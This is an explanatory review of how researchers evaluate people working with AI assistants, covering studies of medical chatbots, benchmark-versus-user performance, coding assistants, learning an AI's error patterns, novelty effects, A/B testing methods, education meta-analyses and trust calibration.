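When every participant works both with and without the system, the order affects the results because people get faster with practice. Suppose a programmer needs T minutes for a task, an assistant saves her e minutes, and practice saves another p minutes on whichever task comes second. If she uses the assistant first, she takes T − e minutes with it and T − p without it, so it appears to save only e − p. If she uses it second, it appears to save e + p. Researchers therefore counterbalance the order by having half of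 the participants start with the assistant and half without it. The average apparent saving across the two halves is ((e − p) + (e + p)) / 2 = e, so the practice effect cancels out.

When each person works both with and without the assistant, varying the order cancels the effect of practice only if practice helps equally in both orders. A programmer who learns a trick from the assistant may use it on a later unassisted task, which shortens her time and makes the assistant look less useful than it is. Researchers can avoid this by having each person work either with the assistant or without it, but this requires more participants because differences in skill between the groups add noise.

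Random assignment makes it possible to tell whether the assistant caused a difference in results. If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, the groups differ only by chance in skill, motivation and anything else nobody measured. When the results differ by more than chance can explain, the assistant must be the cause, at least for these people, these tasks and this session. Lepine and colleagues consider laboratory experiments better than field experiments at identifying causes, but less informative about real work. Laboratory researchers can also usually see more of how people do a task, while field researchers often see only the finished product.

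### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. The study randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of three language models or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

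Each participant worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

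| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Much of the loss occurred before participants had any advice to judge. A relevant condition came up in only about 69 per cent of conversations, averaged over the three models. The formula for the doctor and her assistant treats the model's accuracy, m, as fixed, but in a conversation m depends on what the user types. In the 30 transcripts the researchers read, 16 of the opening messages contained only part of the necessary information, and seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later.

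Participants then left many of the good suggestions they received out of their final lists. They kept a relevant condition at most about half the time (34.5 / 69), even assuming that everyone who named one got it from the chatbot. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. In the participants' final lists, 38.7 per cent were relevant, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

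In one case, two participants described symptoms of the same type of brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an inconsistency in the model. It may be, but sudden onset is also an important warning sign of such a haemorrhage, and a doctor would have asked about it.

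The fall from 94.9 to 34.5 per cent probably overstates the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so longer lists had more chances to be correct, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller for choosing a course of action, which allowed only one answer, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance. The models also date from 2024, and nobody in the study was actually ill.

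Existing automatic tests would not have predicted these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent where its users scored below 20. They also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, which named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations. The simulated patients struggled to name a condition in different scenarios from the real participants.

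*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a complete written case and what a patient tells the model. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

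People with medical training can benefit much more from a model than the public does. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 medical students. Those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 per cent and zero. A result for one group of users doesn't carry over to another, though training may not explain the whole contrast, because the students and the public worked on different cases.

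### Benchmark questions and coding tasks

People and models can be compared more closely when they answer the same questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested 650 online workers, in sessions of about 25 minutes, on questions from a set of 396 taken from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some workers had to try each question themselves before asking the chatbot. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its "together" columns cover the workers who could ask the chatbot straight away.

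| Subject | GPT-4o: person alone | GPT-4o: model alone | GPT-4o: together | Llama: person alone | Llama: model alone | Llama: together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school maths | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

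On average, GPT-4o alone scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama alone. When people used the models, the difference fell to 9 points, or 5 points among workers who had tried the question first. A company choosing between the two models on benchmark scores would therefore expect a far larger benefit from the stronger one than these users got.

Only 34 per cent of the conversations resembled a benchmark run, with the user entering the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that people using GPT-4o got wrong, even though GPT-4o alone had answered them correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36 per cent of those conversations. More often, the user had asked a slightly different question, for instance by leaving out information needed to solve a maths problem.

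The researchers made such slips more likely by disabling copy and paste. They wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind rather than on the screen, which is reasonable, but an office worker with the question in an email would paste it. The models' scores also depended on the answer format. GPT-4o got 49 per cent on high school maths when it had to reply with a single letter, and 85 per cent, the figure in the table, when it could write freely.

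These conversations also helped improve simulated users. Before training, the simulator made too few mistakes, and its accuracy on each question had a correlation of 0.41 with that of real GPT-4o users. Training raised the correlation to 0.63. Such a simulator might help developers screen new versions between studies, although it has only learned how people behave in sessions like these.

An earlier experiment, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compared benchmark scores with the time people need for programming. The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. They had either no assistant or one of seven models, which supplied suggestions in the editor or answered questions in a chat window.

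People without an assistant took 400 seconds per task on average. GPT-3.5 models saved 78 seconds, CodeLlama-34b models saved 64 and GPT-4o saved 60, while the smaller CodeLlama-7b models added 10. Only the saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no assistant significantly increased the number of tasks people finished.

Better benchmark scores generally went with faster work, but not in proportion. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19 per cent higher than the chat version of CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and its users were 22.8 per cent faster (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 38.7). GPT-3.5 scored 85 per cent higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3 per cent faster (−11.2 to 24.6). The intervals overlap too much to establish that the larger benchmark gain sped users up less, but the results do show that a large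 benchmark gain need not bring an obvious gain in speed.

Whether a person adds anything to the model depends largely on which of them is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

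*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) is one exception to that average. Participants answered questions with an assistant that looks up passages in documents, and they were more accurate than the assistant alone at every model size tested. They could also open the source document. About a quarter preferred to use the document and the assistant together, which let them catch errors in a way that the workers in ChatBench could not.

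### Learning when Marvin is wrong

Most of these experiments gave people only a few tasks, so they had little chance to learn when the model makes mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, designed a game to study how people learn this. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned the worker nothing.

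Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. If q is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average when 4q > 16(1 − q), or q > 0.8. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so prior knowledge of the objects didn't help, and workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong to earn money.

Bansal and colleagues followed one worker through a version in which Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. She lost money on a small red circle and started overriding Marvin on those, but kept accepting his advice on small blue ones. After several losses she learned to override the blue ones too, then made a mistake on a red one. Finally, she worked out that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her mistakes before round 45 and played almost perfectly afterwards.

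The researchers tracked workers' learning by calculating regret, the difference between what a worker earned in a round and what someone who knew when Marvin was wrong would have earned. Regret was 4 cents for rejecting correct advice and 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. Average regret fell over the rounds, which suggests that workers' mental models were improving.

The researchers hired 25 workers for each version but dropped the lowest-performing quarter to remove spam, leaving about 19 per version. Some of the dropped workers may have tried honestly and failed to learn, so the average learning curve probably overstates how well workers learned.

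Workers learned Marvin's errors more easily when a simple rule described them. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two. They did worse when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider. Two assistants with the same accuracy can therefore lead to different results, depending on how predictable their errors are.

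In other versions, the rule was less reliable. Workers still improved when Marvin was always right outside the problem category and wrong 85 or 70 per cent of the time inside it. When Marvin was wrong 85 per cent of the time inside the category and also 15 per cent of the time outside it, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50 per cent.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that people find such two-sided errors hard to learn, but the payoffs could also explain the result. Outside the problem category, accepting Marvin's advice now earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right there. A worker might have understood the pattern and still pressed "compute" because an average gain of 1 cent was not worth the risk of losing 16.

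### Many rounds and many months

Ma and colleagues cite this game when describing long-term evaluation, as evidence that users' trust "evolved with prolonged exposure and interaction". But the game measured change over rounds, and at ten seconds a round, a worker would finish 100 rounds in 17 minutes, which is a short-term evaluation by the SPHERE card's own definitions. The game also measured reliance, by recording whether people accepted advice, rather than how much they trusted Marvin.

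Running many rounds in one session is still a good way to find out whether people can learn an AI's pattern of errors and roughly how many examples they need. If people cannot learn the pattern with instant feedback and money at stake, a doctor who hears about her AI assistant's mistakes weeks later is unlikely to do better. If people do learn it in the game, that is weaker evidence that the doctor would, because she may never hear about some mistakes. She also has patients to look after, whereas the workers in the game only had to work out when Marvin was wrong.

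Rare errors are also hard to study in one session. Suppose an assistant makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 1,000. A participant who completes 100 rounds has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent, chance of seeing at least one such mistake. A doctor who uses the assistant for ten cases a day on 220 days a year sees 2,200 cases and has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one that year. Researchers could make dangerous mistakes more frequent in the session, but participants would then learn to expect them more often than they occur in practice.

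Doing 100 rounds in a row also gives people little time to forget. A worker who has just discovered the problem with small circles might remember a week later only that something was wrong with circles. In the clinic, a model update may also change which cases the model gets wrong in the meantime. Regret that falls over half an hour could rise again over several months if the doctor gets used to accepting proposals and stops checking them. To find out whether such changes occur, researchers have to measure the same people again on later days.

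### Limits of a single session

A small one-session study can easily miss a useful effect. In RealHumanEval, average task times had a standard deviation of 153 seconds. With 30 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is 153 × √(2 / 30), or about 40 seconds, so the difference has to be around 80 seconds, more than a fifth of the average task time, to reach statistical significance. Halving this threshold would take 120 people per group. Short online sessions can make samples this large affordable, and Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses for each model.

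The choice of tasks can determine the result, and a larger sample does not make the tasks more realistic. In RealHumanEval, people with an assistant were 26.3 per cent faster at manipulating data and 17.1 per cent faster at editing existing code, but 11.4 per cent slower at algorithmic puzzles. A study that used only puzzles might have concluded that assistants slow programmers down. Mozannar and colleagues also chose tasks that an experienced programmer could finish in under 20 minutes, and they acknowledge that real programming tasks can take hours to months.

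Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for measuring their work. People using CodeLlama-34b finished tasks faster than those using CodeLlama-7b, but rated their assistant as less helpful (3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.2). They accepted 5 per cent of its suggestions in the editor, compared with 9 per cent for the smaller model. Some complained that the suggestions ignored the rest of their code, and the larger model's chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the smaller model's. These problems did not make people slower, though a company might lose customers over them.

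The ratings were also first impressions. Participants in RealHumanEval had one easy task to get used to the interface, and the novelty effect may raise or lower people's opinions of a system they have used for half an hour. Experience with similar tools may help, and 66 per cent of participants already used AI for coding at least once a week, but users familiar with chatbots in general still have to learn where a particular one fails.

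Finally, a session can measure how well people work with a system without showing how using it changes them. The medical students more than doubled their share of correct diagnoses while they had the language model. The trial did not measure how well they would diagnose similar patients without it a month later, or whether, after a year of using such a model, they would still form their own opinion before consulting it.

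## Novelty effects and what repeated sessions reveal

Almost everyone in a one-session experiment is new to the system, and beginners may get more or less out of it than they will a month later. The best-known reason the benefit might shrink is the novelty effect, in which people's extra enthusiasm for a new system fades. *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) cites earlier research in which activity trackers and smart speakers lost their appeal in this way, while some game-like learning systems kept theirs.

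### A falling curve and a rising one

Suppose an assistant raises people's scores on a task by an amount that depends on how long they have used it:

effect(t) = 5 + 15·exp(−t)

Here t is the number of weeks since the first session. Five points of the benefit last, and the other 15 come from novelty and shrink by about 63 per cent each week. Researchers who test people in their first session will report a benefit of 20 points, and those who test them at week three will report about 5.7. Both measurements are correct, but the second is a better guide for a customer who plans to use the assistant for a year.

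Running the study longer doesn't help if the researchers average the results over the whole period. The average benefit over the first three weeks is 9.8 points, well above the benefit at the end, because the average includes the effect of early enthusiasm.

A first session can also underestimate an assistant's later effect. Suppose a second assistant is awkward at first but becomes more useful as people learn how to use it, so that effect(t) = 12 − 10·exp(−t).

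| Weeks since first session | Benefit of first assistant | Benefit of second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 11.5 |

A company that compares the two assistants in a single session will choose the first, which leads by 18 points. The ranking reverses after about nine days, and in the long run the second is worth more than twice as much.

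Novelty can fade while people are still learning. If novelty adds 15·exp(−t) points and learning adds 15·(1 − exp(−t)), the total is 15 points every week. Scores can therefore stay flat even when there is a novelty effect, and they may rise only because people learned faster than their enthusiasm faded.

### Four processes that resemble novelty

Results can also change over the weeks because people are reluctant to give up old habits, because they get better with practice, because someone is watching them, or because dissatisfied users leave. The invented scores below show a typical pattern for each. Each cell gives the average score with the assistant, then the average for a control group without it.

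| Process | First session | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 80 / 60 | 71 / 60 | 67 / 60 | 66 / 60 |
| Old habits fade | 62 / 60 | 68 / 60 | 71 / 60 | 72 / 60 |
| Practice at the task | 80 / 60 | 80 / 70 | 80 / 73 | 80 / 74 |
| Observer in first session only | 75 / 70 | 65 / 60 | 65 / 60 | 65 / 60 |
| Weaker users leave | 70 / 60 | 72 / 60 | 74 / 60 | 75 / 60 |

Someone who has done a job one way for years may avoid a new tool at first, or use it half-heartedly. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, call it a "primacy effect" when engagement grows as people adopt an innovation. If old habits cause the slow start, people who never used the old version should show little or none of it.

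Practice with the assistant produces a similar rise, though the rise should depend more on the number of sessions than the number of weeks. Practice at the task itself can make the assistant's benefit appear to shrink. In the table, people with the assistant score 80 throughout, but the control group improves from 60 to 74, so the benefit falls from 20 points to 6. An analyst who plots only the difference between the groups will see what looks like a novelty effect, even though nobody has lost interest.

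People may also work harder or give kinder ratings when a researcher is in the room, which psychologists often call the Hawthorne effect. This effect depends on the researcher's presence rather than the user's experience. If she attends every third session, scores should rise in those sessions and fall in the others. A control group that she watches equally closely should show the same changes, so the difference between the groups stays at 5 points in the table.

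When dissatisfied users leave, the average of those who remain can rise without any of them improving, as in the earlier example of the chatbot whose weaker users gave up. Departures can raise or lower average use, depending on how analysts count the people who left. Suppose 50 people send a chatbot ten requests a week and another 50 send two, for an average of six. If the light users all quit, the average rises to ten among those who remain, but falls to five if analysts enter a zero for everyone who left. Entering zeros can make it look as if the whole group is losing interest. Plotting each person's use separately shows that the heavy users still send ten requests a week.

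### Tests in online experiments

Companies that run websites have dealt with these patterns for years, because they often decide whether to release a change after a few weeks of testing. At Microsoft, where Sadeghi and colleagues worked, teams typically ran more than 1,000 randomized A/B tests a month.

One of these experiments, on Microsoft's news page, replaced a button that opened the company's email site, Outlook.com, with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 per cent, clicks on the button next to it by 27 per cent, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7 per cent. The extra clicks on the button declined rapidly over the following days. Sadeghi and colleagues think that people kept clicking because they expected the button to open Outlook.com, and perhaps tried the one next to it to see whether that still worked. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying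 users.

Sadeghi and colleagues call this a novelty effect, but they define novelty as a desire to use new technology, and these users apparently wanted the old button back. The extra clicks came from an old habit and disappeared as people gave it up. A decline over time can show that an early result won't last without showing the cause.

To look for such a curve, analysts plot the difference between the two versions against the number of days since each user first saw the change. The estimates become less precise for later days because fewer users reach them, and those who do tend to be the most loyal. If loyal users respond differently to the new version, the line will slope even if no individual user's response changes over time.

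Staggered start dates solve the second problem. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) proposed randomly dividing all users into groups at the beginning and switching one group after another to the new version. In week three, analysts compare people who have had the new version for three weeks with people who are just getting it. With the falling curve above, the difference would be 5.7 − 20, or −14.3 points. A holiday or a news event in that week affects both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

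The disadvantage is that every start date needs its own group, which leaves fewer people in each. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore propose a method that needs only two groups, known as difference-in-differences:

change due to exposure = (new version now − new version at start) − (old version now − old version at start)

Suppose the tasks get easier, which adds 4 points to everyone's score by week three. People with the assistant then go from 80 to 69.7, and people without it go from 60 to 64. The change due to exposure is (69.7 − 80) − (64 − 60), which is again −14.3. Subtracting the control group's change removes what would have happened anyway and leaves the part that depends on exposure.

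If an experiment has n users and k groups, users vary with a variance of σ², and the same user's behaviour in two periods has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the estimate is then 2kσ²/n for staggered groups and 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n for difference-in-differences. With 15 groups and a correlation of 0.5, these variances are 30σ²/n and 4σ²/n. In a simulated 14-day experiment, Sadeghi and colleagues added an effect that faded at a known rate of 0.333 a day. Difference-in-differences gave an average estimate of 0.339 with a standard error of 0.052. Staggered groups gave 0.581 with a standard error of 2.107, which is too imprecise to be useful.

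The two-group method assumes that time affects both versions equally. If a new feature is more popular at weekends than on weekdays, an experiment that starts on a Saturday will show a decline on Monday. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) warns that weekend launches can closely resemble novelty effects for this reason. It also lists big changes among the experiments most prone to real novelty effects, because people are tempted to explore them in the first few days.

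Model updates can mislead analysts here, as they can in usage logs. If the model improves during a study, a difference-in-differences analysis wrongly attributes the gains to exposure. With staggered groups, analysts can compare people who started at different times but are using the same model in the same week.

Neither method identifies the reason for a change. In another Microsoft experiment, some users saw a special page about new features the first time they opened an application after an update. Views of the regular page fell by 5.07 per cent in the first three days, but by only 1.23 per cent in week three, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to users learning. But the special page appeared only once, and every later launch was the same in both groups, so the drop would probably have shrunk even if nobody had learned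 anything.

### Ten sessions with a writing assistant

Long and colleagues ran one of the first studies of whether people still find a generative AI tool useful once they know it well. Their tool helps scientists write the opening of a "Tweetorial", a series of posts that explains a technical topic to the public. The user enters a topic, and GPT-4 makes suggestions in several steps, from everyday examples to a personal anecdote and a draft. The user can choose or edit a suggestion before moving on, and writes the final version in the seventh step. In an earlier experiment, ten people found the work less demanding with such a tool than without it, but they used it for only one 60-minute session.

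For the new study, 12 researchers in computer science each wrote ten openings in ten sessions over three weeks in 2023. (A thirteenth dropped out after the first day.) Each session took about 20 minutes, plus ten minutes for a questionnaire, and participants received $150 for completing all three weeks. A member of the team watched the first, fourth, seventh and tenth sessions and interviewed the participant for half an hour after each of these except the first. Participants could see and rewrite the prompts that the tool sent to GPT-4. They could also skip most of the work by accepting a "quick hook", a complete opening that the tool produced at the start.

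In interviews after sessions seven and ten, Long and colleagues asked participants when they had fully understood the tool. Eleven named a session between the third and the sixth, with an average of 4.27, or 1.42 hours of use. The researchers call the period up to that point familiarization. During it, participants explored the tool, and several mostly accepted what it offered. Afterwards, participants could anticipate its output and knew which steps deserved their time, and ten had settled on their own routine.

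The tool's average usefulness rating rose from 5.47 out of 7 during familiarization to 6.32 afterwards. Long and colleagues report this as a 12.1 per cent improvement, dividing the 0.85-point increase by the scale's seven points. Relative to the earlier rating, the increase is 15.5 per cent. Participants also rated their own performance higher (6.19, up from 5.15) and felt less time pressure, though they found the work about as mentally demanding as before. They accepted the quick hook in only 13 of 120 sessions, often rejecting it because it was wrong or badly written.

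Long and colleagues conclude that there was no novelty effect. The ratings are evidence against a large one, because they would have collapsed by the third week if they had followed the falling curve above. But a net increase could also occur if people gained more from learning than they lost as the novelty wore off.

Ratings may even have dipped early on. The usefulness rating was 5.82 in the first session but averaged 5.47 across all sessions up to the end of familiarization, including the first. If both figures come from the same question, the remaining early sessions averaged about 5.4, so ratings fell before they rose.

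One unusual participant may explain some of that dip. He worked on theoretical topics with few everyday uses, which the tool handled badly, and he never felt that he fully understood the tool. Long and colleagues counted all ten of his sessions as "before", out of 57 such sessions. If his ratings averaged 4, the other participants' ratings would have averaged about 5.8 before familiarization ended, and the improvement would be about 0.5 points instead of 0.85.

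A more serious problem is that participants chose the dividing line themselves, in hindsight. One explained that he had stopped exploring because he was satisfied with the output. If people say they understood the tool from the moment it began to work well for them, their later ratings will almost inevitably be higher. Comparing ratings by session number would have avoided this. Five of the eleven named session four, which ended with the first interview. Talking about the tool for half an hour may have helped them understand it.

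The study had no control group writing openings without the tool, so it can't separate the effect of experience with the tool from that of practice at writing openings. The ratings came from participants whom the tool's developers were paying and interviewing, and no outsiders judged the texts. Because participants were paid, the fact that they came back ten times is weak evidence that they would have kept using the tool on their own. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on self-reports and suggest that future studies also measure time, have others assess the work, and record whether people abandon the tool.

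Long and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the editable prompts. Participants rewrote 89 of the 720 available prompts, for instance to keep the model on topic, to ask for 20 suggestions instead of five, or to request a text for teenagers. Ratings rose for prompt editing (from 5.07 to 5.87) and for the notes and bookmarks that supported it (from 3.44 to 4.30), but not for any of the seven steps. This makes the explanation plausible, but testing it would require a second group of participants who couldn't edit the prompts. The result may not apply to a diagnostic assistant whose settings a hospital has locked, for example, because its users would have less to discover.

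Usefulness ratings hardly changed between the second and third weeks (6.03 and 6.06). They may have leveled off, but at the start of the third week the team added a feature that imitated each participant's writing style, and its novelty could have hidden a decline.

The figure of four or five sessions also comes from one fairly simple tool, and Long and colleagues expect people to need longer with less linear systems.

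### Study length in education research

Education researchers have many more studies that last for weeks, because they can add a computer program to an existing course. They combine the results in meta-analyses, averaging the effects across experiments and testing whether the effects vary with features such as study length.

*Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching* (Kulik, Kulik and Cohen, 1980) combined 59 evaluations from a time when computers were still new to most students. Computers improved course results and attitudes only slightly, but they considerably reduced teaching time. In general, the results depended little on how the experiments were designed.

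For chatbots, the average effects are larger, but the findings on study length conflict. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) describes Deng and colleagues' (2025) analysis of 69 experiments, in which longer use produced stronger effects. Wu and Yu (2024) found the opposite in 24 studies. In Tech & Learning's *Do ChatGPT-Style AI ChatBots Help Students Learn?*, Yu explained that the chatbots excited students in short studies, and that this excitement temporarily raised their interest and performance.

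The next table compares two analyses that report an effect for each length of study. The first column of results comes from Deng and Yu's 2023 meta-analysis, as summarised in Clearing House Unterricht's *Chatbots im Unterricht* (2024). Hardly any experiments with ChatGPT had appeared when the meta-analysis was published. The other figures come from *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and cover students' knowledge and skills. Effects are in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets.

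| Length of study | Deng and Yu | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 week | 0.78 (39) | 0.62 (21) |
| Up to 4 or 5 weeks | 1.06 (11) | 0.39 (27) |
| Up to 8 or 10 weeks | 0.56 (18) | 0.81 (38) |
| Longer | 0.60 (2) | 1.02 (37) |

The differences in Deng and Yu's analysis were not statistically significant, and only two of their results came from studies longer than ten weeks. The differences in the newer analysis were significant, and Huang and colleagues describe them as a "dose–response" relationship, in which more use brings more benefit. This description doesn't quite fit, because the effect was smaller for durations of one to four weeks than for durations under one week.

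A novelty effect is a change in the same people, but each row contains different students, courses and tests, so the dip may not be a novelty effect and the rise that follows may not be learning. Teachers who plan a chatbot into a whole term may also use it more thoughtfully than researchers who try it out for an afternoon. Huang and colleagues found effects of 0.90 where the model acted as a tutor and 0.44 where it served as a simple tool. They tested the model's role and the study's length separately, so if tutors were more common in the long studies, some of the apparent benefit of length is due to tutoring.

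Larger effects in longer studies would not rule out novelty anyway, because knowledge accumulates. Suppose the falling curve gives the extra points a student gains each week from using a chatbot. Her total advantage after t weeks is then 5t + 15·(1 − exp(−t)), or 14.5 points after one week, 29.3 after three and 55 after eight. The benefit measured by a final exam therefore grows with the length of the course, even though the chatbot's weekly contribution falls by three quarters.

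Study length is also a poor measure of exposure, since a ten-week course may include the chatbot in every lesson or only once. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, now records the "dose" of an intervention instead of its duration. The researchers found strong evidence that dose helps explain why results differ between studies.

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a widely cited meta-analysis of 51 studies that favoured using ChatGPT for four to eight weeks. It reported "large positive" effects on student performance, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026 with *Retraction Note* (Wang and Fan, 2026). GovTech reports that the notice mentioned only "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" and identified no specific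 errors.

The retraction matters for the newer analysis too, because Huang and colleagues took part of their coding scheme from Wang and Fan. Huang's team extracted its own data from 133 studies, so the retraction doesn't automatically invalidate its figures. But the two teams searched much the same literature, so their agreement that longer use helps wasn't independent confirmation even before the retraction.

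An experiment in a single course could provide better evidence on novelty than either comparison. Teachers would randomly assign students to work with or without the chatbot, give both groups a short test of new material every two weeks, and record how much each student used the chatbot. If its benefit came mainly from excitement, the gap between the groups' scores should shrink from one test to the next.

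## How trust and mental models change over weeks and months

As people get used to a system, their excitement changes, and they also revise how well they expect it to perform and learn which outputs need checking. A doctor who trusts her AI assistant more each month may have learned that it performs well, or she may be about to start missing its mistakes. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure her trust and her reliance more than once and compare both with how often the assistant is right.

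### Measuring the same people again

Trust is an attitude, so most researchers measure it by asking people how strongly they agree or disagree with statements such as "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot". They ask again days or months later.

People's ratings of an AI can stay the same even when they are learning. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did ten trials on each of three kinds of task with advice from an AI. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of the 7,200 trials, they gave the same rating as before.

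The researchers compared these answers with those of an ideal learner who starts with an expectation p, based on the equivalent of S earlier observations:

new expectation = (S × p + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Suppose S is 10 and the learner expects the AI to be right 90 per cent of the time. One success raises her expectation to 10/11, or 90.9 per cent, and one failure lowers it to 9/11, or 81.8 per cent. If she answers in multiples of five, she will still say "90" after the success but "80" after the failure, so her answers show only the drop. Biswas and colleagues accept that rounding may explain some of the unchanged answers, and that their data cannot distinguish it from a real failure to learn.

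To measure reliance, researchers mix wrong proposals in with right ones and calculate, for each session, the share of right proposals that people keep and the share of wrong ones that they catch. The second share is hard to measure because wrong proposals have to be fairly rare for the mix to seem realistic. If a doctor sees ten wrong proposals in a session and catches half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or 16 percentage points. A fall from 50 to 40 per cent would be too small to detect in her results alone, though it would show in the average of 50 doctors. In a doctoral thesis on AI support for decisions, Zhang found that people were especially prone to over-rely on AI recommendations when decisions were difficult and after repeated interactions.

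Usage logs also record reliance, though people often call it trust. Digital Watch's headline *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* refers to trust, but Anthropic's logs contain only approvals and interruptions.

Diaries record opinions soon after the event, so they depend less on memory than a single interview at the end of a study does. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), people who sought emotional support from generative AI answered 12 questions, some of them about trust, after each such conversation over two weeks. The researchers asked for at least three entries and also held 24 interviews of 25 to 75 minutes. Three entries are too few to reveal much of a trend in one person. People who lose trust and stop using the chatbot also stop making entries, because they have no new conversations to report.

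Trust and reliance can diverge because people have reasons other than trust to use or avoid a system. *Dear Diary* (Butler, 2024) combined a randomized trial of AI coding tools at a large software company with a three-week diary study. With regular use, developers came to see the tools as more useful and enjoyable, but their views on the code's trustworthiness did not change. A developer can reasonably use such a tool more each week without trusting its code more, provided she tests that code.

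### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when a user's expectation matches how well the system performs. Suppose the diagnostic assistant proposes the right diagnosis in 76 of 80 routine cases and 12 of 20 unusual ones, or 88 of 100 overall. A doctor who expects it to be right 88 per cent of the time has calibrated trust on average. But she slightly underestimates it on routine cases, where it is right 95 per cent of the time, and badly overestimates it on unusual ones, where it is right 60 per cent of the time.

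This affects which proposals she checks. Suppose a check always reveals any mistake, but is worth her time only if the chance of a mistake is above 20 per cent. If she expects 88 per cent accuracy everywhere, she will check nothing and let all 12 mistakes through. A colleague who knows both figures will check the 20 unusual cases, catch eight mistakes and miss the four among the routine cases. The two doctors have the same average trust, so the difference in what they catch comes from their mental models.

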